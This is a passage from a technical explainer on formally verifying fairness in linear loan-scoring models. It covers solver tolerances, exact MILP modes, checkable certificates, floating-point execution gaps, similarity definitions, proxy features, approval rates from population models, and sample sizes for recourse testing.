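Most solvers compute with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, about 16 in the usual 64-bit format. Many operations round their results, so a solver cannot require constraints to hold exactly. According to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling*, Gurobi by default accepts a constraint that is violated by up to 0.000001 and an integer variable that is up to 0.00001 away from a whole number. These tolerances stay the same however large the other numbers in the problem are.

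A large switching constant can turn such an error into a false violation. Suppose the lender awards 0.1 points for each weekly working hour and approves loans at 8 points, and similar applicants may differ only in their group. The group changes a decision only if the other features total at least 7 but less than 8. No real applicant has such a total, because those without a job have 0, 4, 6, 10, 14 or 20 points and those with one have at least 10. But suppose the user writes the hours rule as hours ≤ 1,000,000 × employed. The solver may accept a value of 0.00001 for "employed" as zero, and the rule then allows 10 hours of work:

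| | Outside group A | In group A |
|---|---|---|
| savings | 6 | 6 |
| 0.00001 of a job | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10 hours of work a week | 1 | 1 |
| group | 0 | 1 |
| total | 7.0001, refused | 8.0001, approved |

With 168 as the constant, the same error would allow less than 0.002 hours. Gurobi also suggests indicator constraints, which encode "no job, no hours" directly, but models that use them often take longer to solve.

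The user can show that this pair is false by setting "employed" to 0 and checking the rule again. However, the solver may already have used the pair to skip other regions. If it is minimising the refused applicant's score, it skips every region that cannot beat the false pair's score, and one of those may contain a real violation. Rejecting the pair therefore doesn't prove that no violation exists. The user has to correct the encoding and run the search again.

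Tolerances can also put an applicant in the wrong class. Suppose a fitted model gives 13.9999995 points for a home instead of 14, and the threshold is 15. A home owner in group A with no savings or job has a score of −0.0000005, so the classifier refuses the loan. But the solver can accept this score as satisfying g(x) ≥ 0. The same person outside the group clearly misses the threshold, so the solver reports a violation even though the classifier refuses both. The margin τ does not prevent this, because it applies only to the applicant the solver treats as refused.

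For regressors, the user also has to compare δ with the solver's bound rather than with the best solution found. Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, note that commercial solvers by default stop when these two values are within 0.0001 to 0.01 per cent of each other. A solver might therefore report 9.9995 as the largest difference while its bound is 10.0004. If δ = 10, that bound doesn't rule out a violation.

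Hoen and Gleixner used exact arithmetic to check whether a simplified version of SCIP had closed each region correctly on 107 problems, 50 of which were numerically difficult. In the overwhelming majority of cases every decision was correct, and errors, where they occurred, typically affected fewer than ten regions. A linear model with moderate weights and small constants should be among the easier cases.

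Models built to deceive a verifier are more dangerous than ordinary ones. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) ran neural-network verifiers on a network that other researchers had designed to cause rounding errors inside the verifier. Three of the eight set-ups that gave a result missed the planted behaviour, and all three relied on optimisation.

### From an approximate answer to a proof

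The first remedy is to choose better numbers. If the features are whole numbers and the weights and b have two decimal places, multiplying the weights and b by 100 makes every score a whole number. The lowest approved score and the highest refused score are then at least 1 apart, which is a million times the constraint tolerance. Switching constants should be as small as the rules allow, and every feature should have a finite range.

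Finite ranges also make it possible to repair a bound that rounding has spoiled. In the earlier branch-and-bound example, the constraints were 6u + 4v ≤ 24 and u + 2v ≤ 6. Adding 0.75 times the first to 0.5 times the second proves that 5u + 4v ≤ 21. Now suppose rounding has turned 0.75 into 0.7499. The sum becomes

4.9994u + 3.9996v ≤ 20.9976.

The value of 5u + 4v can exceed 20.9976, since it is 21 at u = 3 and v = 1.5. The missing part of that sum, 0.0006u + 0.0004v, is at most 0.01 because u and v are at most 10. So 5u + 4v ≤ 21.0076 is certain, which proves that there is no violation for any δ of 21.0076 or more. Hoen and Gleixner call this method safe bounding. It needs only a few exact multiplications, and it also works on the multipliers that Farkas' lemma provides for a region with no solutions. If the repaired bound is too weak, an exact linear-programming solver can settle the region,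 but more slowly.

SCIP 10.0, released in November 2025, is the first version of the solver with an exact mode. Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025) explain in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* that this mode still computes mostly in floating point, but makes every bound safe against rounding error and solves a relaxation exactly when faster methods fail. When it finds a promising solution, it rounds the integer variables, fixes them and solves for the others exactly.

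The exact mode accepts only MILPs, so it can handle the classifier encoding with two inequalities but not the product of two scores or a Mahalanobis distance.

Hojny and colleagues tested SCIP's exact mode on MIPLIB problems, running each problem three times with a two-hour limit per run. The exact mode finished 161 runs, while floating-point SCIP finished 235 with the same features and 342 with its default settings. They estimate that exact solving takes three to four times as long as floating-point solving with the same features and about ten times as long as with the default settings, though the factor varies greatly between problems. For queries that take a few seconds, like those about recourse, the added time is small.

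### A proof that another program can check

Exact arithmetic does not protect against programming errors, and a modern solver has several hundred thousand lines of code. In *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2017) therefore proposed that the solver record its proof as a list of statements, called a certificate, which a much simpler program can check line by line. SCIP's exact mode uses their certificate format, VIPR.

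For example, probing showed earlier that group membership never changes a decision in the original loan score at a threshold of 19, because 6s + 10j + 14h cannot equal 18. A certificate for this could read:

| Line | Statement | Reason | Assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6s + 10j + 14h ≥ 18 | given: approved in group A | |
| 2 | 6s + 10j + 14h ≤ 18 | given: refused outside it | |
| 3 | h ≤ 0 | first case | line 3 |
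| 4 | 0 ≥ 2 | combine lines 1 and 3 with s ≤ 1 and j ≤ 1 | line 3 |
| 5 | h ≥ 1 | second case | line 5 |
| 6 | s + j ≤ ⅔ | combine lines 2 and 5 with j ≥ 0 | line 5 |
| 7 | s + j ≤ 0 | round line 6 down | line 5 |
| 8 | 0 ≥ 4 | combine lines 1 and 7 with s ≥ 0 and h ≤ 1 | line 5 |
| 9 | 0 ≥ 2 | lines 4 and 8 cover both cases | nothing |

"Combine" means adding multiples of inequalities, and the real certificate lists the multipliers. Line 4 is line 1 minus 6 times s ≤ 1, 10 times j ≤ 1 and 14 times h ≤ 0. It shows that an applicant without a home has at most 16 points, two too few. In the second case, the home leaves at most 4 points for savings and a job, so 6s + 10j ≤ 4 and hence 6s + 6j ≤ 4. Dividing by 6 gives line 6, and since s + j is a whole number, it must be 0. The applicant then has only the 14 points for the home, four too few. Because h is a whole number, every applicant falls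 under one of the two cases, so line 9 needs no assumption.

The checker only has to do arithmetic with fractions. It doesn't need to know how the solver found the cases or the multipliers.

A certificate can also be far shorter than a plain search. In the earlier problem with seven features worth 2 points each, plain branch and bound needs 139 regions, but a certificate needs only halving and rounding, with no splitting into cases.

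Cheung and colleagues tested the format on 107 problems. For the 39 easier problems that SCIP solved both with and without certificates, the average solving time rose from 23 to 48 seconds, partly because SCIP could not use some of its faster bounding methods when producing certificates. Checking took 12 seconds. Certificates averaged 77 megabytes, or 10 after another program removed redundant lines and compressed the file. On 17 of the 107 problems, the certificate reached the 10-gigabyte limit before the solver finished.

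The checker could contain errors too, but it is small enough to verify. Hojny and colleagues mention one with a formal proof of correctness in the proof assistant HOL4. In *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates*, Wood, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead translate each certificate into a logical formula that existing logic solvers can check, and formally verify that the two are equivalent.

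### The missing step before the search

SCIP's certificate starts from the problem that remains after presolving, so it does not cover the simplifications made during presolving. Some of these remove valid solutions as long as at least one optimal solution remains, and VIPR has no rule for removing solutions this way. The user can switch presolving off, but the search may then take much longer.

If all variables are 0 or 1 and all coefficients are whole numbers, another proof system, VeriPB, can certify a wide range of presolving steps, as *Certifying MIP-Based Presolve Reductions for 0–1 Integer Linear Programs* (Hoen, Oertel and colleagues, 2024) shows. VeriPB can add, multiply, divide and round inequalities, and it also has a rule for discarding solutions. To use this rule, the proof must include a recipe that turns every discarded solution into one that satisfies all the constraints and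 is at least as good.

For example, suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are worth 2 points each and no other rule uses them. The solver can then require x₁ ≥ x₂, which discards applicants who have only the second feature. The recipe swaps the two values, which leaves the score unchanged. Many points-based scores meet VeriPB's conditions once each age band or level has its own 0/1 variable.

If no certificate is available, the user can run the same problem on solvers that work in different ways. CPMpy, software by Guns and colleagues, translates one description of a problem with whole-number variables for integer-programming, logic and several other kinds of solvers. Comparing their answers would expose an error that only one solver makes, although agreement between them is not a proof.

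### The model on paper and the program that runs

A certificate proves a property of the exact sum, but the lender's program computes that sum in floating point. Suppose a home is worth 0.7 points, a job 0.2 and savings 0.1, and the lender approves loans at 1 point. An applicant with all three has exactly 1 point. A program that adds 64-bit floating-point numbers in the order 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 gets 0.9999999999999999 and refuses the loan. If it adds them in the order 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7, it gets 1 and approves the loan.

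The program does not store exactly these weights, either. For instance, it stores 0.1 as a number slightly greater than one tenth. The exact sum of the three stored weights is just under 1, so under a proof about those weights, this applicant would be refused. SCIP's exact mode reads 0.1 in a problem file as exactly one tenth, so the user has to enter the stored weights as fractions to verify them.

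Szász and colleagues argue that every verifier they know of has this problem, because these verifiers prove properties of the ideal model. The deployed model may add numbers in a different order, and that order may even change between runs. They study neural networks, but their proofs use only a sum of fixed numbers, so the finding also applies to linear models.

For a linear model, the size of the error is easy to bound. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses a standard result that holds for any order of addition. If b counts as one more feature with a constant value of 1, and there are n features in total, the computed score differs from the exact one by at most

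((1 + u)ⁿ − 1)(|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|),

apart from a negligible term for numbers very close to zero. Here u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers and 2⁻⁵³ for 64-bit numbers. With 100 features whose absolute contributions add up to 100 points, the error e is at most about 0.0006 points in the 32-bit format and about a trillionth of a point in the 64-bit format.

For a regressor, this is almost enough to extend the proof to the deployed program. Each of the two predictions can be off by up to e, so the deployed program has no violation if Δ + 2e is at most δ.

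A classifier is harder to protect. The verifier can search for pairs of similar inputs x and x′ with g(x) ≥ −e and g(x′) ≤ e, and if there are none, the program has no violation either. But any input that scores within e of zero satisfies both conditions when paired with itself, so the test can succeed only if no valid input scores that close to zero. A points-based score easily meets this requirement if its threshold lies halfway between two whole numbers, but a model with a continuous feature such as income usually does not.

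One exception is when the protected attributes have zero weight and nothing else may differ. Both inputs then lead to the same calculation, so the program gives them the same decision as long as it always adds in the same order. If the order varies, the same applicant could get different decisions on different runs if their score is near the threshold.

Murray tested how much rounding matters in practice, using neural networks that a formally verified certifier had declared robust. For ordinarily trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for tiny changes to the input, between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size. Murray then added a constant of one million to one layer and cancelled it in the next. The network was almost as accurate as before, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were now false.

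The same trick works on a linear model. The loan score gives 0 points for renting, 4 for living with parents and 14 for owning a home, and its threshold is 16. No combination of the other features gives exactly 15 points, so the one point for being in group A never changes a decision. Adding 16,777,216 to the points for each type of housing and subtracting it from b changes nothing on paper, because every applicant has exactly one type. But just above 16,777,216, the 32-bit format contains only even whole numbers. If the program adds b last, a home owner in group A with no savings or job gets 16 points instead of 15 after rounding, and the lender approves the loan. Outside group A, the same person has 14 points and is still below the threshold, so the program has a violation that the model on paper does not have.

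A points-based score adds whole numbers, so in 32-bit floating point it has no rounding error, whatever the order of addition, as long as every intermediate total stays within ±16,777,216.

Szász and colleagues built more extreme networks. One had an accuracy of 98.11 per cent with 64-bit numbers and 0.11 per cent with 32-bit numbers, and all ten verifier set-ups missed attacks of this kind. This result applies only partly to linear classifiers, which lack the later layers that can amplify a small rounding error into any behaviour in a neural network. Rounding can change a linear classifier's decision only if the score is within e of zero, and an auditor can calculate e from the weights and ranges.

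Steps before and after the sum can also change decisions. If the program rounds incomes to the nearest thousand before scoring, the verifier has to use the rounded income as its feature. A program that runs a logistic model may compare the probability with one half instead of the score with zero. For a score of −10⁻¹⁷, 64-bit arithmetic gives a probability of exactly one half, so this program approves an applicant whom the model would refuse in exact arithmetic.

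The most direct solution would be to verify the program's code. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent and a wrong one on 3 per cent, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. A linear score is a single layer with one output, so they may be able to verify one.

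## What does a "no violation" answer leave undecided?

If the solver's proof is correct and the lender's program behaves exactly like the mathematical model, the lender knows that no two similar applicants get different decisions. But people who ask for such a check usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model puts one group at a disadvantage, and the proof may not show that.

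### The choice of who counts as similar

With a threshold of 18, the original loan score has no violation if similar applicants may differ only in their group. If they may also differ in savings, it has a violation. A home owner without a job gets 14 points without savings and 20 with them, so the lender refuses one applicant and approves the other. Both applicants can be in the same group. This is a problem if savings are not a good reason to treat people differently, which a person has to judge because the solver's answer doesn't settle it.

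A proof of no violation under one set of similarity constraints also holds for every stricter set, because stricter constraints only remove pairs. An auditor who faces several proposals can therefore start with a set loose enough to allow every pair that any of them allows. If the model passes, the auditor doesn't need to choose between the proposals, but if it fails, the auditor has to check them separately.

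Different assumptions can give very different results. Cheon and colleagues tested part of a British score for allocating donor livers, which estimates how long a patient would survive without a transplant. They measured how often the estimate rises when a patient develops cancer, under three assumptions about what else changes in the patient's record. For simulated patients aged 40 to 59, the estimate rose in about 10 per cent of cases under one assumption and in more than 50 per cent under the other two.

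Loose constraints can also guarantee a violation. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025) point out in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* that violations are inevitable if a decision depends on a continuous feature and similar people may differ slightly in it. For example, any income threshold separates some people with almost the same income. They therefore count a pair with different decisions as a violation only if the model is confident about at least one of them, an approach taken from earlier work on neural networks. In a logistic model, a confidence above 0.7 means a score more than ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, away from zero. The classifier then passes whenever Δ, the largest score difference between similar inputs, is at most 0.85. However, the user has to justify the 0.7 threshold as well as the tolerances.

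*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) leaves the definition of similarity to the people who set the policy, and warns that defining it is not simple. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) suggests that a panel of experts could rate a small sample of pairs, but adds that no method based on such a sample can guarantee fairness for every pair.

The similarity measure can depend on the group. Dwork and colleagues describe a view of affirmative action in which the strongest members of a disadvantaged group count as similar to the strongest members of the other group, because unequal access to resources may have held them back. Suppose the best candidates in the two groups score 80 and 95 in an exam, and a college admits anyone who scores at least 90. The college treats equal scores equally, but it fails under this measure because it admits only one of two candidates who count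 as similar.

### Features that carry the same information

If the compared inputs may differ only in a protected attribute, a model that ignores that attribute passes, as the models trained without it did. Researchers call this standard fairness through unawareness. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes it as too permissive, because a feature such as a postcode can be closely related to ethnicity.

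For example, suppose the lender removes the point for group A and keeps the threshold of 18. It then approves home owners who also have savings or a job, so applicants who differ only in their group get the same decision. Suppose also that 60 per cent of group A own a home but only 20 per cent of the others do, and that in each group half have savings and half have a job. If the three features are independent within each group, the lender approves 45 per cent of group A and 15 per cent of everyone else.

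For linear regressors, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, turn the search for such features into an optimisation problem. They look at components of the model, which keep a fraction αᵢ between 0 and 1 of each term:

P = α₁w₁x₁ + … + αₙwₙxₙ.

A component P is a proxy if it correlates strongly enough with the protected attribute and influences the prediction enough. The association is the squared correlation between P and the attribute, and the influence is the variance of P divided by the variance of the prediction.

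The exact search maximises the influence among all components with enough association. This problem is not convex, so Yeom and colleagues also give an easier version. It replaces the standard deviation of P with an upper bound, the sum of the standard deviations of its terms, which is linear in the fractions αᵢ. If even this bound is too low, the model has no proxy. Otherwise the question stays open. (The easier version is also the safer one. In one run, the exact search stopped early and returned an influence of 0.0065, although the easier version had found a component with 0.0080.)

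One regressor predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 90 features, none of which directly measured race. The protected attribute was the difference between the percentages of Black and white residents. Its squared correlation was 0.48 with the actual crime rate and 0.65 with the predictions, so the model strengthened the association. The feature most closely related to race had a squared correlation of 0.73 with it, but a component built from 58 features reached 0.85. Removing that one feature would therefore not have solved the problem.

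The searches took less than a second. They need data, unlike a proof about every valid input, because the correlations describe a particular population.

Some proxies may also be acceptable. In a model that imitated a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting, much of the association with race came through gang membership. Yeom and colleagues let the user exempt one such feature, but the user must justify the exemption.

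### Similar people and unequal groups

Individual fairness allows large differences between groups if their members differ in the features that define similarity. Dwork and colleagues illustrate this with two loan advertisements, one of which offers better terms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people belong to a minority. People with low credit scores all count as similar to one another, as do people with high scores, but the two sets are far apart. Ninety members of the minority and 90 other people have low scores.

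If everyone with a high score sees the better advertisement, similar people get the same treatment. But the advertisement reaches only 10 per cent of the minority, compared with 90 per cent of everyone else.

Dwork and colleagues prove that if all distances lie between 0 and 1, the largest gap in rates that their condition allows equals the earthmover distance between the two groups. This is the smallest average distance that the members of one group would have to move to make their distribution match that of the other. In the example, let the distance be 0 between people on the same side and 1 between people on different sides. Then 80 per cent of the minority would have to move a distance of 1, so the earthmover distance is 0.8, the gap between 10 and 90 per cent.

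A hostile lender could exploit this by replacing the weaker advertisement with a message that drives people away. The lender would lose 90 per cent of the minority and 10 per cent of the others, while still treating similar people alike.

Equal interview rates don't guarantee fairness either. A company could interview minority candidates at the same rate as others but deliberately choose the weakest, so that it can later justify hiring none of them. The strongest minority candidates would then not get an interview.

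### Computing approval rates from a population model

Vidal and Ferry note that group criteria depend on how the features are distributed, so a verifier needs a model of the population as well as the classifier. Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models*, show how much can depend on the population. Their example is a linear classifier for health insurance:

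9.37 × income + 9.75 × fitness − 0.34 × (aged 40 or over) ≥ 9.4.

The classifier accepts 86 per cent of people under 40 and 24 per cent of the rest. The age penalty equals only about 0.04 on an income scale of roughly 0 to 1, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in income and fitness.

Their program, FVGM, computes such rates for classifiers with 0/1 features and whole-number weights. Let prob(i, t) be the probability that features i to n add up to at least t points. If feature i equals 1 with probability pᵢ, independently of the others, then

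prob(i, t) = pᵢ × prob(i + 1, t − wᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) × prob(i + 1, t).

After the last feature, the probability is 1 if t is zero or less and 0 otherwise. The program stores and reuses each result, so it builds the same table of totals as before, with probabilities instead of yes-or-no entries. It finds the highest approval rate by setting the protected attributes to their most favourable values, and the lowest by setting them to their least favourable values.

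In one of their examples, a classifier gives one point each for the protected attribute and for features q and r, subtracts one for feature s, and approves at 2 points. The probabilities of q, r and s are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. People with the protected attribute need at least 1 point from the other features. They get it with probability 0.85 if they have q and 0.35 if they don't, so their approval rate is

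0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.55.

Everyone else needs both q and r but not s, and the probability of that is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14. A search for a violating pair would find one here, but it would not reveal the gap of 41 percentage points.

FVGM handles related features with a Bayesian network, which records the dependencies between features and their probabilities. If 60 per cent of people with the protected attribute have q but only 30 per cent of the others do, the approval rates become 65 and about 11 per cent. FVGM tries every combination of the features in the network, so its running time can grow exponentially with their number. It handles features outside the network with the table alone.

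Ghosh and colleagues compared FVGM with three other programs on 100 problems from five data sets, with a limit of 900 seconds per problem. FVGM solved all of them and was 10 to 100 times faster than the others. VeriFair, which relies on sampling, solved more than 90. Justicia, which uses a probabilistic form of logical satisfiability, ran out of time on about 20. FairSquare, which uses a logic solver to bound the probabilities, solved at most five.

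To test accuracy, they generated problems with two to five features for which they could calculate the right answer. Their measure was disparate impact, the lowest approval rate divided by the highest. For one type of linear classifier with five features, the correct average was 0.089. FVGM gave 0.094, and the others gave at least 0.233. (One passage in the paper divides the highest rate by the lowest and then checks that the result is at least 1 − ε. Every classifier would pass that check.)

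Ghosh and colleagues say the others make errors because they don't account for relations between features. VeriFair's errors may come more from the population model than from the method. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), which introduced VeriFair, also tested it on Bayesian networks, with a probability of error of at most one in 10 billion, but that guarantee is of little use if the population model is wrong.

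FVGM's answers are estimates when the original model has continuous features or fractional weights. In the experiments, it divided each continuous feature into at most ten ranges, multiplied the weights by at most 100 and rounded them. Ghosh and colleagues chose these settings by comparing the converted classifier with the original on data. This comparison does not guarantee a limit on the error.

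The numbers are still useful for comparing models. FVGM showed that two methods of adjusting training data usually reduced bias, but both made a German Credit model treat men and women less equally. The model's disparate impact fell by 0.06 with one method and 0.12 with the other.

### How common are the violations?

If the point for group A is restored and only the group may differ, the loan score has a violation at thresholds of both 15 and 17. Group membership changes the decision at 15 only for home owners with neither savings nor a job, and at 17 only for people who have savings and a job but no home. If the first description fits one applicant in 500 and the second fits one in four, the second model affects far more people, but both fail the exact check. The lender can use validity rules to exclude impossible pairs, but not home owners without savings or a job, because some exist.

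Zhao and colleagues measure what share of the input space is affected, for collections of decision trees. Such a model divides the inputs into boxes and gives the same prediction throughout each box. Their program, BoxQTE, goes through pairs of boxes with opposite predictions and adds up the volume of the inputs that have a similar input in the other box. The user can read off upper and lower bounds on the share at any time. In all 25 tests on models with 50 trees, BoxQTE reached the exact share, after 131 seconds on average.

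For one German Credit model, changing the applicant's age could alter the decision for only 0.04 per cent of inputs. Themis, the random tester from John and colleagues' experiment, found 12 such inputs in an hour, and the best of the four testing tools found 1,930. After BoxQTE mapped the affected regions, it could produce almost a million such inputs within 32 seconds.

A linear classifier's boundary is usually slanted, so its inputs do not divide into a few such boxes. But for small points-based scores, the table of totals already gives the number of affected combinations. Neither count reflects how common each input is among real applicants.

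### What 299 samples can establish

Cheon and colleagues estimate how often a prediction responds to changes in a person's features by sampling changes the person could make and counting how many lead to the desired decision. To sample efficiently, they split the features into groups that no rule connects and draw a change for each group separately. They still use a solver, which runs an integer program on each draw and rejects those that break a rule.

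Suppose that at least 1 per cent of the possible changes would work. The probability that n independent samples all fail is then at most 0.99ⁿ. To rule out a response rate of 1 per cent or more at the 5 per cent error level, this has to be below 0.05, so

n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The test therefore needs at least 299 samples, and 299 is enough only if none shows a response. If one does, the test needs at least 473 samples in total. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 per cent takes at least 2,995 samples. These numbers do not depend on how many features the model has.

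Estimating the rate itself can require more samples. A 95 per cent confidence interval that is at most 10 percentage points wide needs 402 samples, and halving the width raises this to 1,574.

A person may have recourse even when their response rate is low. If only one of 10,000 possible changes leads to approval, 299 samples will probably miss it, and the auditor will correctly conclude that the rate is below 1 per cent, even though that one change may be easy to make. The 5 per cent error level also applies to each person separately, so an auditor who tests thousands of people should expect some errors unless they correct for the number of tests.

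In an experiment on data from 29,400 released prisoners, the test found that 17.3 per cent of those predicted to reoffend had fixed predictions, meaning a response rate below 1 per cent. The permitted changes included clearing their earlier arrests. Cheon and colleagues then removed one restriction at a time and found that age at release and a record of drug abuse were the fixed features with the most effect.

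Relaxations are less safe for response rates than for proofs. The fractional changes they add never remove a change that works, but they can lower the share of changes that work. This may explain a result from Cheon and colleagues, who used a relaxation to choose a hard-to-evade model for detecting automated Twitter accounts. Under the relaxation, none of the flagged accounts could escape detection by changing their features, but under the exact rules, 57.1 per cent could.

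### Choosing between a proof and an estimate

An exact check has a clear advantage over random sampling when violations are rare. If 0.04 per cent of cases are violations, 299 random draws have only an 11 per cent chance of including at least one, but a lender with a million such cases would have about 400. Rarity also offers little protection against someone trying to exploit the model, because they can search for violations deliberately.

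A change in the population can make estimates out of date, but it doesn't invalidate a proof. In the example where the lender ignored the group, if home ownership outside group A rose from 20 to 40 per cent, the approval rate there would rise from 15 to 30 per cent with the same model. An exact check needs no data on applicants, so the lender can run it before anyone applies.

For a model with continuous features, the exact answer may be known in advance, as it was for John and colleagues' relaxed problems. It is then more useful to know how many applicants a violation affects, which has to be estimated from realistic data.

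Sampling also works when the auditor cannot see inside the model. Cheon and colleagues used it on language models, which are far too large for the exact methods described here. This advantage matters less for a linear model whose scores are visible, because n + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to work out all n weights and the constant b. If the auditor sees only the decisions, recovering the weights exactly is harder, and sampling may be the only practical option.
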